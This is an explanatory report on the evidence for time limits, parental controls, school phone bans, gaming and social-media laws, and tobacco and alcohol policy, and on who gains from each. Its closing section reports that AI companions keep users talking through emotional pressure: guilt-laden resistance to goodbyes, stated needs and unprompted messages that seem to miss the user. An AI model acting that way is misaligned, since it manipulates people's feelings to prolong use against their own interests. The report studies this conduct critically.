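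If that pattern holds for timers, a tool that works equally well for everyone could still widen the gap in control. For example, if a timer saved each user 25 minutes of unwanted use a day, and 30% of graduates but only 10% of other people turned it on, graduates would save an average of 7.5 minutes and everyone else 2.5. If guided set-up raised uptake to 89% in both groups, both would save an average of about 22 minutes. These uptake rates are invented, but they show how much guidance may have contributed to the similar benefits for people with and without a degree in Allcott and colleagues' experiment.

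None of these experiments measured time with AI companions. A timer could limit Replika much as it limits Instagram, because people use Replika mainly for company. It would work less well for the many people whose companion is a general chatbot. If someone blocks ChatGPT after an hour of late-night conversation and the block is still on the next morning, they can't use it for a job application. That gives them a good reason to override the limit or never set one.

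## Limits set by parents and schools

Self-imposed limits help only people who want them, and many children don't. In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents in particular may show little demand for tools that set such limits. An adult can set the limit instead. A parent can lock an app at 9 p.m. even if the child doesn't foresee, or doesn't accept, that the app will be tempting.

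In 2020, Meta's researchers internally described teenagers as very vulnerable to novelty and reward, without "a mature frontal cortex to help impose limits," according to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the New Mexico ruling that held Meta responsible for a public nuisance.

A limit can also block use that the child wants and benefits from. The same court found that social media helps members of marginalized groups find support they may lack where they live. A parent who disapproves of that support can use the controls to cut it off. So a drop in minutes of use doesn't prove that a parent's limit helped.

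### What a parent needs

Parents need time to enforce a limit. Software can lock a child's phone while they are at work, but someone still has to set up the software, respond when the child asks for another half hour, and notice when the lock stops working. A parent who works nights can't easily check whether a child's phone is out of the bedroom.

Parents also need to know what to block. California Insider's *At Social Media Trial, Grieving Parents Quietly Wait Their Turn* reports that at the Los Angeles trial over social media addiction, a lawyer for Google showed the court how few taps it takes to turn off features such as autoplay. But parents could only reduce YouTube's short videos, not remove them. Some teenagers also keep a second Instagram account that their parents don't know about. *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (2026), a statement to the US Senate by one of the plaintiff's lawyers,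 reports that Meta knew about these accounts and had a team working to increase their use.

Limits also depend on adults' authority, which weakens as children get older. An 8-year-old usually has to hand over a tablet when told to, while a 16-year-old with a part-time job can buy another phone.

Parents' time and technical skill probably vary with income and education, for the same reasons that make self-set limits harder to keep. Good figures on parental-control use by income or education are hard to find. Uptake may be as low as it is for optional tools on Instagram and TikTok. If better-educated parents turn the controls on more often, the gap in control among children could widen, though this is an inference rather than a finding.

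### Project MYST

In February 2026, lawyers in two trials disclosed Project MYST (the Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends survey), an internal Meta study of parental supervision carried out with the University of Chicago. The study tracked about 1,000 teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study*, which covered the New Mexico trial. One in three teenagers reported compulsive use of Meta's platforms. Lanier adds that the researchers linked the survey answers to the teenagers' recorded Instagram activity, which most surveys of this kind can't do.

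The researchers looked at whether parents followed their children on social media, monitored their accounts and set rules. None of this was associated with how attentive teenagers felt they were to their use or how much control they felt they had over it. The result was the same whether parents or teenagers reported the monitoring.

In the Instagram records, teenagers whose parents monitored their accounts scored higher on a measure of potentially problematic use and spent more time on the platform. Those whose parents followed them also spent more time on it and opened it more often.

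The study didn't assign supervision at random, so its data can't show that the platform's design entirely overwhelms parents' efforts, as Lanier concludes. Parents may step in because a child is already using Instagram too much, which could make a useful limit look harmful, as the invented example below shows.

| Invented example | Teenagers who struggle | Other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Daily minutes without supervision | 180 | 60 |
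| Daily minutes with supervision | 150 | 30 |
| Share whose parents supervise them | 80% | 20% |

In this example, supervision cuts every teenager's use by 30 minutes a day. But if the two groups are the same size, supervised teenagers average 126 minutes a day, compared with 84 for unsupervised ones, because most supervised teenagers are the ones who struggle.

The same problem affects the finding on self-control. If parents mainly supervise children with weak self-control, and those children then report as much control as anyone else, supervision may have helped them or done nothing. Following a teenager on Instagram also doesn't limit their use, so the study is a poor test of blocking access at bedtime. The American Bazaar describes the study as showing that time limits and restricted access had little impact, which is a stronger claim than a correlation can support.

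By contrast, a 2024 study by Al-Shoaibi and colleagues, cited in the ABCD Study's *Raising Resilient Teens*, found that less parental monitoring and more family conflict were associated with more screen time in early adolescence. This result is also a correlation, so the two results together don't establish what effect supervision has.

MYST also found that teenagers with trauma in their lives were more likely to report problematic use, according to testimony by Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist whom New Mexico paid as an expert witness. The Albuquerque Journal reported her testimony, and the American Bazaar describes the finding as a link between stressful life events and trouble moderating use. The study can't separate weaker control from a greater need for relief. Poverty could matter indirectly, since New Mexico's health department counts living in an under-resourced neighborhood,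 along with abuse and neglect, among the adverse childhood experiences that raise the risk of mental health conditions.

ProPakistani (2026) quotes the study as finding that "parental and household factors" had little association with how attentive teenagers were to their use. If those factors included income, this would be direct evidence against large differences in control between social groups. Neither Lanier nor the Albuquerque Journal reports whether income was included. A separate Meta diagram in Lanier's testimony lists low socioeconomic status among the traits that put people at highest risk, but it is undated and gives no figures.

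Meta's reported responses mostly address the lawsuits as a whole. Its lawyers accused New Mexico's prosecutors of cherry-picking evidence, according to the Associated Press story *One in three teens ‘experienced problematic use’ of Meta platforms* (Lee, 2026). Bryce Bartlett, a Meta vice president for research, disputed any causal link between social media and teenagers' mental health problems, according to *Meta VP disputes link between social media, teen mental health* (Swift, 2026).

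In Los Angeles, the companies' lawyers pointed to the tools available to parents and suggested that a lack of supervision and a troubled family life had harmed the plaintiff. MYST weakens that argument, though it doesn't refute it for a particular family. By August 2026, Meta had promised stronger parental controls, among other changes (Psychiatric Times, 2026).

### School phone restrictions

A school can apply the same rule to every pupil, regardless of how much time their parents have to set limits. By May 2026, at least 37 US states had laws or policies restricting phones in schools. Louisiana prohibits pupils from possessing a phone during the school day, while California and New York leave the details to school districts.

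The largest American study, *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026), covers one of the strictest methods. Pupils lock their phones in pouches with magnetic locks when they arrive and carry the pouches until the end of the day. Using records from Yondr, which sells the pouches, the researchers compared changes at schools that adopted them with changes at similar schools that didn't.

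The pouches reduced phone use. Teachers reported that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. Location signals from phones on school grounds fell by about 30% by the third year. This figure understates the change among pupils because it includes adults' phones and phones that are on but not in use.

The benefits were smaller than that drop might suggest. Average test scores hardly changed, and the researchers ruled out a gain above 0.008 standard deviations. Attendance, online bullying and pupils' attention in class didn't measurably improve. Pupils' well-being fell by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first year, but by the second year after adoption the effect was positive, at about 0.16. Some of that recovery could reflect yearly changes in who attended the schools rather than children getting used to the rule.

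Studies elsewhere have found anything from no academic effect to a modest gain. Lichand, Moreno-Louzada and colleagues (2026), in *The Educational Impacts of School Phone Bans*, studied middle schools in Rio de Janeiro, which banned phone use other than for teaching in 2023. They used schools that already had strict rules as the comparison group. Most of the other results in the table come from Allcott and colleagues' review of earlier research.

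| Place and rule | What the researchers compared | Academic effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States, lockable pouches | Schools with pouches and similar schools without | About zero on average; up 0.9 percentile points in high school math; slightly negative in middle schools |
| A Florida district, phones silenced and out of sight all day | Schools with more and less phone activity before the ban | Up 0.6 percentile points in the second year |
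| Rio de Janeiro, no phone use except for teaching | Schools without and with strict rules before the ban | Up 0.06 standard deviations, or about 2.4 percentile points for a middling pupil |
| Norway, middle school bans | Schools that adopted bans at different times | Girls' grades rose |
| Sweden, school bans | Schools that adopted bans at different times | No effect |

Figlio and Özek's result from Florida seems to conflict with the pouch study, since a milder rule produced a larger average gain. This may be because many schools that bought pouches already told pupils to keep phones out of sight, so the pouch study measures what a stricter rule adds to a weaker one. But most pupils in those schools were still using their phones in class before the pouches arrived, so the old rules can't have had much effect. The size of the academic benefit is uncertain, and even the largest figure in the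 table is small.

Abrahamsson's Norwegian study also found that bullying fell and girls had fewer mental health consultations. In Sweden, Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors looked for academic effects like those in an earlier English study and found none.

### Who gains and who gets punished

If phones distract some pupils more than others, a school ban should most help those with the weakest self-control or the least support at home. Some European evidence fits this. In England, Beland and Murphy found that bans raised test scores mainly among lower-achieving pupils. In Norway, Abrahamsson found larger benefits for girls from poorer backgrounds.

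After Brazil restricted devices in schools by national law in January 2025, pupils at risk of problematic smartphone use had modestly fewer conduct problems by June, and the improvement lasted through October. But their conduct scores were still borderline or high, and their inattention and emotional problems didn't improve, according to Psychiatric News' *Banning smartphone in school may not do much for mental health*. These results are from the law's first year, so later ones may differ.

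In the American results, test scores under phone restrictions fell slightly in middle schools and rose in high schools, even though younger pupils usually have weaker self-control and might be expected to benefit more. Allcott and colleagues suggest that younger pupils may replace their phones with other disruptive behavior. Phone activity also fell less in middle schools, so the restrictions had less chance to help.

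A ban can also hurt the pupils who break it. In the pouch study, suspensions rose by about 16% in the first year and then returned toward their earlier level. Figlio and Özek saw a similar short-lived rise in Florida, and it was largest among Black pupils. Suspended pupils also miss class, and at home they have their phones all day.

A school-wide average doesn't show which pupils learned more or which were suspended. A school could therefore report a small average gain while a few pupils, perhaps those with the weakest control, bear most of the harm. This risk may be lower with pouches than with a rule that teachers have to enforce, because pupils have fewer chances to disobey when their phones are locked. But pupils can still break a pouch open or refuse to use it, and the rise in suspensions occurred in schools with pouches.

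### Teaching pupils to limit themselves

Schools can also teach pupils how apps hold their attention and how to resist. In the brief, Allcott and colleagues cite an experiment by Joshi, Kaur and Song in which a digital wellness program reduced college students' self-reported signs of addiction. College students are older than the pupils most school programs would reach and have chosen to continue their education, so younger or less motivated pupils might gain less.

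The pooled effects of prevention lessons are harder to estimate than those of treatment. The large average reductions in symptoms that Zhang and colleagues found are a poor guide to how a few lessons would affect a whole class, because most pupils have few symptoms to begin with.

Lessons reach children whose parents know little about phone settings. But they are still a high-agency measure, because pupils have to apply what they learn themselves. They could complement a phone ban, which applies only while pupils are at school.

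### One rule for all or one for each family

Parents who set a limit alone also face the problem that their child's friends may not have one. A 12-year-old without a phone can miss the group chat where classmates make plans. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign founded in 2017, tries to solve this with a collective pledge. Parents promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when most pupils are about 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same grade and school have signed. More than 145,000 families have joined.

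That number shows demand for the pledge but not whether it works, because families who sign may have planned to wait anyway. Ten signatures are also easier to collect where parents know each other and rarely move. Since lower-income parents in the United States tend to give children phones earlier, the pledge may spread most easily among families who already wait longest, though nobody appears to have tested this.

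A school rule avoids both problems, because it covers the child's classmates and doesn't depend on what each parent can manage, but the school has to be able to enforce it. Katherine de La Rosa Salazar, an assistant principal in Albuquerque, testified in the New Mexico case that schools can't effectively police pupils' use of Instagram. Allcott and colleagues found wide variation in how American schools apply their phone rules, even in states that require strict ones. Schools with too few staff could struggle to enforce limits, as parents with too little time do.

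School rules also cover only a little over a fifth of an American teenager's waking hours, since the school year has about 180 days of roughly seven hours. In August 2022, Meta estimated that 7.4% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week did so late at night, at times likely to displace sleep. Locking phones in pouches at school doesn't affect late-night use, although a national age limit might.

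None of these studies measured the use of AI companions. Locking away phones should keep pupils from talking to a companion between classes, but many pupils can open a chatbot on a school laptop instead. If lonely teenagers use companions mostly at night, limits at home will usually be the ones that matter. Blocking a general chatbot would also stop teenagers from using it for homework. Alerts and controls inside the chatbot might let parents restrict some uses without blocking it entirely, but a parent would still have to be available to respond to the alerts.

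## Legal limits on games, social media, alcohol, tobacco and gambling

A law can limit use in every home, including those where no parent has time to enforce a rule. It helps only if companies comply and users can't easily get around it. South Korea's night-time gaming ban hardly reduced time online, and four in five Australian under-16s were still using social media three months after a ban took effect. China's strict 2021 limit on gaming worked better, and it cut internet use by about as much in poorer families as in richer ones. But the best evidence that a law can narrow a social gap comes from tobacco and alcohol prices.

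### Gaming curfews and playtime limits

In November 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used surveys of about 244,000 adolescents to compare those covered by the law with older ones. Relative to the older group, the younger group's daily internet use fell by 3.6 minutes in 2012 and 3.2 minutes in 2013. By 2014 there was no reliable difference. The law had no effect on internet addiction or hours of sleep.

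A small average effect can include a larger effect on a few people. If one adolescent in ten used to play after midnight, an average cut of 3.6 minutes across all adolescents would mean 36 minutes for each of those players. But average sleep didn't change, which makes a large benefit for night-time players less likely.

Girls, pupils with low grades and pupils who exercised little initially reduced their internet use more than other pupils did, and their reductions lasted longer. Children from poorer families tend to get lower grades, so the law may have briefly helped them more, though grades are only a rough indicator of family income.

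In 2021 the South Korean government decided to repeal the law, a low-agency measure. According to Bahk's *Korea to lift game curfew for children*, the ministries' reasons were that many children had moved to mobile games the curfew didn't cover, and that the curfew could infringe children's right to make their own decisions. The government kept a separate, high-agency system that lets parents or under-18s choose the hours when games are available.

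China went further in November 2019, when it limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect with records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track play. The records covered 7 billion hours of play and about 2.4 billion player profiles, far more than China's population.

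The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. The average weekly share of profiles that met this definition rose from 0.77% in the 11 weeks before the rule to 0.88% in the 11 weeks after it. The share rose more in several countries without such limits, so the rule probably didn't cause the increase. The researchers also found no reduction among 10,000 players who were active in all 22 weeks. They think the most plausible explanation is that the policy didn't work.

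The data can't show this for children because they don't include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest gaming company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playtime on its games in September 2020. If minors also made up 6.4% of heavy players in the Unity data, and the rule had stopped all of them from playing heavily, the overall share of heavy players would have dropped only from 0.77% to about 0.72%. That share often changed by more from one week to the next. The researchers had also decided in advance to ignore any change smaller than a doubling of the odds, in either direction, and a rule that applied to so few players could hardly have produced a change that large.

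Zendle and colleagues acknowledge the missing ages and suggest two ways the rule could have failed. Children may have played on adults' accounts, or small companies may not have checked ages. Most of the games in the data came from smaller developers, while big companies such as Tencent said they complied. Some children may have moved from the big companies' games to those of smaller developers.

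### China's stricter rule of 2021

In September 2021, China cut minors' gaming allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Zendle and colleagues found no fall in heavy play after this change either, but their data again lacked players' ages.

*Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) used a national survey to compare 16- and 17-year-olds, whom China's gaming rule covered, with 18- and 19-year-olds, whom it didn't, in 2020 and 2022. Among high school students, the younger group's internet use fell by 56 minutes a day relative to the older group's, from an average of 259 minutes. The share who played games at all fell by 10 to 11 percentage points from 58%, and the share who played daily fell by 8 or 9 points from 24%.

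Wang also tested whether the effect varied with family income. An income one standard deviation higher changed the effect by only 3 to 5 minutes a day, compared with an average reduction of about 78 minutes in that part of the analysis. This is the most direct evidence from any of these digital laws on whether richer and poorer children respond differently, and it suggests that they don't. But each survey round had fewer than a thousand high-school-age respondents, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

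Household size mattered more. Students in households of four or fewer people cut their internet use by about 89 minutes a day, while those in larger households showed no clear change. Wang suggests that parents in small families may supervise more closely, or that children with fewer relatives at home have fewer adult accounts to borrow.

Students' study time, grades and health didn't measurably improve with the extra time, and they slept about three minutes less. In a separate analysis of exam scores in one city, Wang found a small decline after students turned 18 and the limit no longer applied, but only in academic programs and areas with high internet coverage. So the rule may have helped a little where exams mattered most and games were easiest to reach.

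Both survey rounds took place during the pandemic. Students reported their own use, and those who knew that the law forbids weekday gaming may have underreported how much they played. The survey also didn't measure how much time students wanted to spend online, so it shows that their use changed but not whether their control over it did.

Other surveys of children also found that gaming fell, but their evidence is weaker. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, followed 459 rural adolescents. Over a year, those who scored as addicted to smartphones cut their phone gaming from 3.5 to 2.6 hours a week, and the others from 2.7 to 2.4 hours. The study had no comparison group, and people picked out for an unusually high score tend to score lower the next time, with or without a new law.

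Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, surveyed 2,715 pupils with an average age of about 11. They reported a compliance rate of 93.6% and a fall in gaming from 60 to 44 minutes a day. But 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, and the law normally allows only three hours of online play. The researchers note that the figure may include offline games. If it doesn't, many pupils who counted as compliant were breaking the rule.

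### Who evades a limit, and what they do instead

In *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 430 young people in China how they responded to the 2021 gaming rule. All of them had played for at least two hours a day before it. About 15% admitted evading the rule, mostly by using a relative's identity, with a rate of 21% in rural areas and 11% in urban ones. Children whose parents often interrupted family time to use their own devices also evaded the rule more. This may be the reverse of a common worry about bans, which is that better-informed families will get around them while others are stuck with them.

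Children need little technical knowledge to use a grandparent's identity, but they can do so only if the grandparent agrees or doesn't notice. Many rural Chinese children live with grandparents while their parents work elsewhere, and Yang and colleagues suggest that some grandparents hand over a phone without restrictions. The rule still depended partly on adults at home, although it was meant to work without any effort from families.

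The young people in this survey weren't a random sample, because teachers in the researchers' social networks invited them. Some participants may not have wanted to admit breaking the law. Rural children may also have been more honest about it than other children, though there is no particular reason to think so.

When the heavy gamers wanted to play but couldn't, 59% watched short videos, 38% went out with family or friends, and 36% played sports. Those without a stable hobby were more likely to turn to videos. The survey had no earlier measure, so it doesn't show whether they watched more than before. Wang found no clear increase in short-video use among high school students. But *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, another study by Wang, used app data and found that use of gaming apps fell while use of social media and e-book apps rose.

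A gaming law may not reduce overuse if children replace games with something just as absorbing. Chinese teenagers' total internet time fell by nearly an hour, which suggests that they didn't replace all the gaming time they lost, at least while they were under 18.

A rule that covers everyone may also influence people through their friends, which a timer on one person's phone is unlikely to do. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes research in which Chinese students played less when their friends did, and the limits on minors were one source of the change. Wang likewise found that 18-year-olds at boarding schools, who could legally play as much as they liked, cut back on daily gaming relative to 19-year-olds.

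### Australia's under-16 ban

Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator published its first data in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March, and the share using social media at all fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. Use fell less than half as much as account ownership, so many children who lost an account presumably kept using social media without one.

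Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that account ownership fell most clearly on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. But most of the under-16s who had an account before the ban still had one in March or had opened another. The regulator blamed weak age checks. A company that systematically fails to comply can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, and in June the government announced plans to double the maximum.

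Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a study by the University of Newcastle in Australia that followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the ban until three months after it took effect. More than 85% of the under-16s still used the restricted platforms. About two-thirds of participants had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or submit a photo. Some 15% to 19% used a fake account, and 9% to 29% used someone else's.

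Daily use stayed about the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. If use among 14- and 15-year-olds would otherwise have risen as it did in the older group, the ban may have reduced it somewhat more than the slight fall suggests. However, the study had only 408 participants, so each age group is small.

Both studies report results by children's age and platform, but not by family income or parents' education. The ban could narrow the gap in use if poorer children's parents had been less able to set limits themselves. It could also widen the gap if richer parents insist that their children obey the law and others don't. The first three months of data don't help show which effect is more likely.

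*Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that the regulator also asked about AI chatbots and found no statistically significant change in children's use of them. This is one of the few direct findings about chatbots from any of these laws. It offers only mild reassurance that children won't replace Instagram with an AI companion, because just 4 in 100 children or so stopped using social media, which left little lost use to replace.

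### Feature bans and default limits in the United States

*Newsom Signs Legislation Banning Addictive Social Media* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1709 on September 10, 2026. According to Common Sense Media, which campaigned for such rules, social media platforms may still give under-16s accounts, but without personalized feeds or autoplay. The law also bans infinite scroll, in which a page never ends.

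This approach keeps the parts of social media that children may value, such as messages from friends, and removes some of the features that keep them on it longer than they intended. If those features mostly add temptation, banning them should reduce unwanted use more than wanted use, but no one has yet measured whether it does. Ingham (2026), in *California bans 'addictive' social media features for under-16s*, reports that technology companies are likely to challenge the law in court. The law also shares a weakness with Australia's ban, because a 14-year-old who claims to be 18 would get the adult version.

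Meta has agreed to a different set of limits to settle a lawsuit. California and other states sued the company in 2023, alleging that it designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by minors and misled families about the risks. Four of the states took the case to trial in Oakland in August 2026. Less than ten days later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

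Under a settlement the parties announced on August 26, Meta would pay up to $17.1 billion according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026), or about $18 billion over ten years according to AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control*. The settlement still needed a court's approval when it was announced. Its main terms apply to users under 18.

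| Part of the service | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Daily time | Two hours on Instagram and Facebook combined, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Long sessions | Mandatory pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. by default |
| Notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. during the school year |
| Feed | An option without personalized recommendations |
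| Likes | No counts of likes or reactions on posts |
| Oversight | Regular checks by an independent auditor and the states |

Unlike most parental controls, the daily limit would apply even if a busy parent did nothing. This should make protection more equal, unless tired parents are quicker to lift the limit when a teenager complains. The settlement would let researchers test this if Meta released figures on which families lifted the limit.

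The two-hour limit would last five years. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, it would fall to 60 minutes on each platform and last ten years. Even then, a teenager could spend an hour on each platform in turn and be online for most of the evening.

In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to join the agreement and argued that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another." Meta has an interest in its rivals facing the same limits, and its claim is too strong. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, about half of the time participants saved went to other apps. This shift still makes a limit on one company much less useful than a limit on all of them.

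### What happened with tobacco, alcohol and gambling

There is little evidence on who benefits from any of the digital laws. Public health researchers have studied this question for much longer, especially for tobacco. In a 2014 review of 77 studies and seven earlier reviews, Hill, Amos and colleagues found strong evidence that price increases narrow the gap in smoking between richer and poorer people. Stop-smoking programs open to everyone tended to widen it, because better-off smokers who joined were more likely to quit. The evidence on mass media campaigns and warning labels was inconclusive.

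Poorer smokers respond more to price because each packet takes up a larger share of their budget. They may have had as much reason to quit before the price rose, but a higher price affects them every time they buy cigarettes, while a stop-smoking program helps only people who enroll and keep attending.

In May 2018, Scotland set a minimum price for alcohol of 50 pence per unit (10 milliliters of pure alcohol), which mostly raised the price of cheap, strong drinks. A 2023 study in *The Lancet* by Wyper, Mackay and colleagues compared Scotland with England, which had no such rule. Through 2020, deaths caused entirely by alcohol were 13.4% lower than expected without the minimum price. Hospital admissions were 4.1% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvements were concentrated in the most deprived 40% of areas.

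Alcohol kills far more people in Scotland's poorest areas than in its richest, so this pattern narrowed the gap in harm. The study measured deaths, not self-control, but many of these deaths follow years of drinking that people had tried to cut down. The pandemic changed drinking habits in both countries in the final year, so the exact size of the effect is less certain.

Some gambling limits apply to everyone, but self-exclusion applies only to gamblers who ask a casino or website to refuse their business. A 2014 review by Gainsbury found that only a small minority of people with gambling problems sign up, and that some of those who sign up keep gambling elsewhere. The low uptake seems similar to that of optional timers, although self-exclusion is harder to undo.

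Norway removed its slot machines in 2007 and later brought in a smaller number of machines that require a personal card and enforce loss limits. In a 2016 review of Norwegian policy, Rossow and Hansen linked the removal to less gambling and fewer signs of gambling problems. The effect of the loss limits is hard to separate from that of having fewer machines, and these results don't show whether poorer gamblers benefited more.

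A uniform loss limit could even protect rich players more than poor ones. In 2016, Norway's state gambling company capped players' total losses at 20,000 kroner a month, roughly $2,000. A well-paid engineer could afford to lose that much, but a part-time cleaner could lose a whole month's wages without reaching the cap. A limit on hours doesn't have quite the same problem, because everyone has the same number of hours in a day, though an hour of lost sleep may harm one person more than another.

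### Are low-agency measures fairer?

In 2016, Adams, Mytton and colleagues argued that public health measures for diet are likely to be less effective and less fair when they demand more of individuals. Suppose using a timer takes four steps, and 90% of people in a well-resourced group manage each step, compared with 70% in a group with less time and help. Then 66% of the first group complete all four steps, but only 24% of the second do (0.9⁴ and 0.7⁴), so a gap of 20 percentage points at each step grows to 42 points overall.

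A measure that needs no effort avoids these losses, so it should be less likely to widen a gap, though it may not narrow one. How much each group benefits still depends on how much it overused the product beforehand and how strongly it responds to the measure.

The results on tobacco and alcohol prices fit this well. So does the similar effect of China's 2021 rule across family incomes, although a rule that helps everyone equally leaves an existing gap unchanged. In a 2013 overview of 12 systematic reviews, Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues found some evidence that tobacco pricing reduces inequalities in health and that media campaigns increase them.

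In the same overview, however, workplace smoking bans also seemed to increase inequalities, even though a ban requires little effort from the smoker. Early bans often covered offices before bars, building sites and other workplaces where poorer people were more likely to work, and a low-agency measure can't be equal unless it reaches everyone.

Enforcement matters for the same reason. If a 13-year-old can get past Australia's ban by entering a false date of birth, the ban works mainly on children who choose to obey it or whose parents make them, which makes it more like an optional timer than a price rise. Zendle and colleagues point out that American teenagers still buy e-cigarettes online despite bans on sales to minors, and that gambling sites that use cryptocurrency often fail to check customers' identities. Evidence from China suggests that some groups could use such loopholes more than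 others, since rural children evaded the gaming rule about twice as often as urban children.

The hypothesis is well supported for prices and plausible for well-enforced limits, but there is little reason to apply it to a rule just because the rule is compulsory.

### The cost to people who don't change

A measure can narrow a gap on average and still hurt many of the people it was meant to help. The invented example below shows how this could happen with a cigarette tax.

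| Invented example | Poorer group | Richer group |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Smokers per 100 people before the tax | 30 | 10 |
| Smokers per 100 people after the tax | 25 | 9 |
| Extra annual cost for each remaining smoker | $500 | $500 |
| Extra cost as a share of income | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The gap in smoking falls from 20 points to 16, but 25 of the 30 poorer smokers keep smoking and now have less money. Scotland's minimum alcohol price had a similar effect on some heavy drinkers. Holmes and colleagues found no clear evidence in a 2022 evaluation for Public Health Scotland that people with alcohol dependence drank less after the minimum price was introduced, and some of those on low incomes cut back on food or bills.

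The economists Gruber and Kőszegi argued in 2004 that this way of counting is too pessimistic. If smokers want to smoke less but give in to temptation, a tax helps them cut down, and poorer smokers benefit more because they respond more to price. In their model, a cigarette tax can even leave poorer smokers better off relative to richer ones. This result depends on how much of the smoking is unwanted. The tax does little to help someone who can't quit, though a government that wanted to be fair could spend the revenue on helping that person.

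Time limits have a similar drawback, except that people lose use they value. Overuse varies widely. Allcott and colleagues estimated that 32% of the adults in their experiment overused social media by more than an hour a day. A strict limit for everyone would help these people, but those who hardly overuse social media would mostly lose time they want to spend on it. The researchers suggest default limits that users can adjust or turn off, which would require only a little effort from people with good self-control. But the people who override a default may include those who most need it.

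Poorer children may find it hard to stop playing, and could lose more from a ban, because they have fewer other things to do. Many Chinese games are team games that children play with friends, and a child in a village with no sports field has less to replace them with than a child in a city. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend building places for outdoor leisure in rural areas. Wang found a slight decline in self-reported well-being after the 2021 rule, which may reflect this loss, though the pandemic could also explain it.

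### Free expression

Legal limits can also restrict what people are free to say, see and play. South Korea's ministries cited children's right to self-determination when they abandoned the curfew. In the United States, courts can strike down a law on this kind of objection before anyone measures its effects. In 2011, the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* that video games are protected speech and struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors.

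AB 1709 is easier to defend than that law because it concerns how a platform presents material, not the material's subject matter. Autoplay seems to have little to do with expressing an idea. A personalized feed is a harder case, since newspaper editors also choose what to show people. Allcott and colleagues support rules on addictive features but admit that these are hard to distinguish from features that are simply engaging. For example, a feed that shows a lonely teenager exactly the videos they love may be both addictive and engaging.

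Laws that restrict minors' access also affect adults, because a platform can't reliably identify children without checking everyone's age. Some adults will not want to link their identity to what they read or watch. Others, who tend to be poorer, have no passport or driver's license, so a badly designed age check could shut them out of services they are legally allowed to use.

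## How AI companions hold on to their users

California's AB 1709 and the Meta settlement target features such as autoplay, which keep people on an app by making it easy to continue. An AI companion can also make leaving feel like letting someone down. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of friendlier chatbots in a four-week randomized trial with 2,028 UK adults. People with friendlier chatbots were sadder when conversations ended than people with colder ones, even though the friendlier chatbots lost much of their early appeal over the four weeks. The friendliness had no detectable effect on participants' well-being.

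### What keeps people talking

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) compares companions with other things people become attached to. A companion answers at any hour and rarely criticizes, whereas a favorite car is always there but can't answer, a celebrity doesn't know the fan exists, and a friend is sometimes asleep, busy or critical. In one survey the paper describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users felt less close to the chatbot than to any of the people in their lives.

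Most of what holds users has a forerunner in older products.

| Feature | Closest older technique | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Endless feeds | A relationship, as well as a page, has no natural end |
| Memory and personalization | Recommended videos | Details from the user's life come back as signs of affection |
| Warmth and agreement | Likes | Approval arrives with every reply and needs no other people |
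| Expressed needs | Tamagotchis, the 1990s digital pets that died if neglected | The companion can explain in words why it needs the user |
| Unprompted messages | Push notifications | The message seems to come from someone who misses the user |
| Resistance to goodbyes | Opt-out buttons worded to cause guilt | The appeal fits the conversation and follows a stated wish to leave |

The most detailed descriptions come from *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a study based on interviews with 16 people about romantic relationships they had with AI companions as young adults. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. The researchers recruited participants on social media, partly by contacting people who had posted about these relationships, so the study gives examples of what can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

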